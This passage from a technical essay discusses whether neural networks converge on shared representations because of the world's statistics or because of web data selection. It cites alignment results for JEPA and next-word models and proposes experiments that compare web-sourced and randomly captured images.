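where ‖K₁ − K₂‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual error never exceeded 18% of this bound.

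The theorem shows that models can reach the same representation without sharing a modality or a single training example, but it assumes that their data has the same distribution, with the same states appearing equally often. Even the bound for different pairs keeps p the same. The proof would still work if "the world" meant "whatever people post on the web". It therefore explains how a shared distribution leads to shared representations, but not whether real models share the world's distribution or the web's.

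The training objective affects how closely a text model's representations match those of a vision model. Balestriero and LeCun trained text models on texts that accompany web images and measured their mutual nearest-neighbour scores with the vision model DINOv2 on Huh and colleagues' benchmark. A JEPA trained on pairs of texts about the same image scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. A model trained to predict the next word of the same texts needed 900 million samples to reach 0.111. After 900 million samples, the JEPA scored 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model about 660 times its size.

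The corpus was the same in the first comparison, so the difference comes from the training method. Next-word prediction trains a model to track an author's wording, which can't be inferred from a picture, whereas two descriptions of one image share only its content. But these experiments don't reduce the role of web data, because the text model learned from texts about web images, paired by picture. This made its training data closer to an image model's than ordinary text would be.

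### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The web is a sample of the world, so one can't train a model on the world's statistics alone, but one can compare samples that people selected in different ways. One could train copies of one network, with the same self-supervised objective, on images from the web and on images from cameras that take pictures at random times in randomly chosen places, so that nobody decides what is worth photographing. Training a separate copy on each half of each collection would show how similar two networks are when they share a distribution but no images.

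| Networks compared | If the world drives agreement | If the web's selection drives agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the web collection | High | High |
| Two halves of the camera collection | High | High |
| Web and camera collections | Approaches the other two as data and models grow | Stays well below them |

The test images should come from a third source. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that models and their capacity are unlikely to fully explain similarity, because every score also depends on the inputs used for the comparison. Some tests should use a single category, such as dogs, and the scores would need the correction for width and depth. Untrained networks and networks trained on procedural images would show how much agreement arises without any data about real objects.

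Researchers could run a stricter test in a simulated world, where they would know the true statistics. They could train two models on the same biased sample, as in the umbrella example, and check whether the models' representations moved towards the sample's statistics or the world's as training became more varied. If the mathematical arguments are right, they would move towards the sample's.

Among existing text results, the small language models trained on different collections come closest to testing this question. Their similarity fell substantially, to 0.58, when they shared no source. Without untrained models for comparison, it's unclear how much of that similarity came from training. The transformers trained on single languages are stronger evidence that similarity can persist without shared text. However, their training texts still covered many of the same topics, which may matter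 because translation between embedding models was much less accurate on unfamiliar subject matter.

In vision, Chen and Bonner's preliminary check is the closest match, and its result favours a shared core that doesn't depend on one collection. The seven CLIP models with similar universality scores are less informative because they all learned from captioned web images. A cleaner test would compare Raugel and colleagues' three matched networks, trained on everyday photographs, satellite images and microscope images, with one another instead of with brains. Matching their dimensions would show what the networks have in common when they share neither the web's selection of images nor a subject matter.
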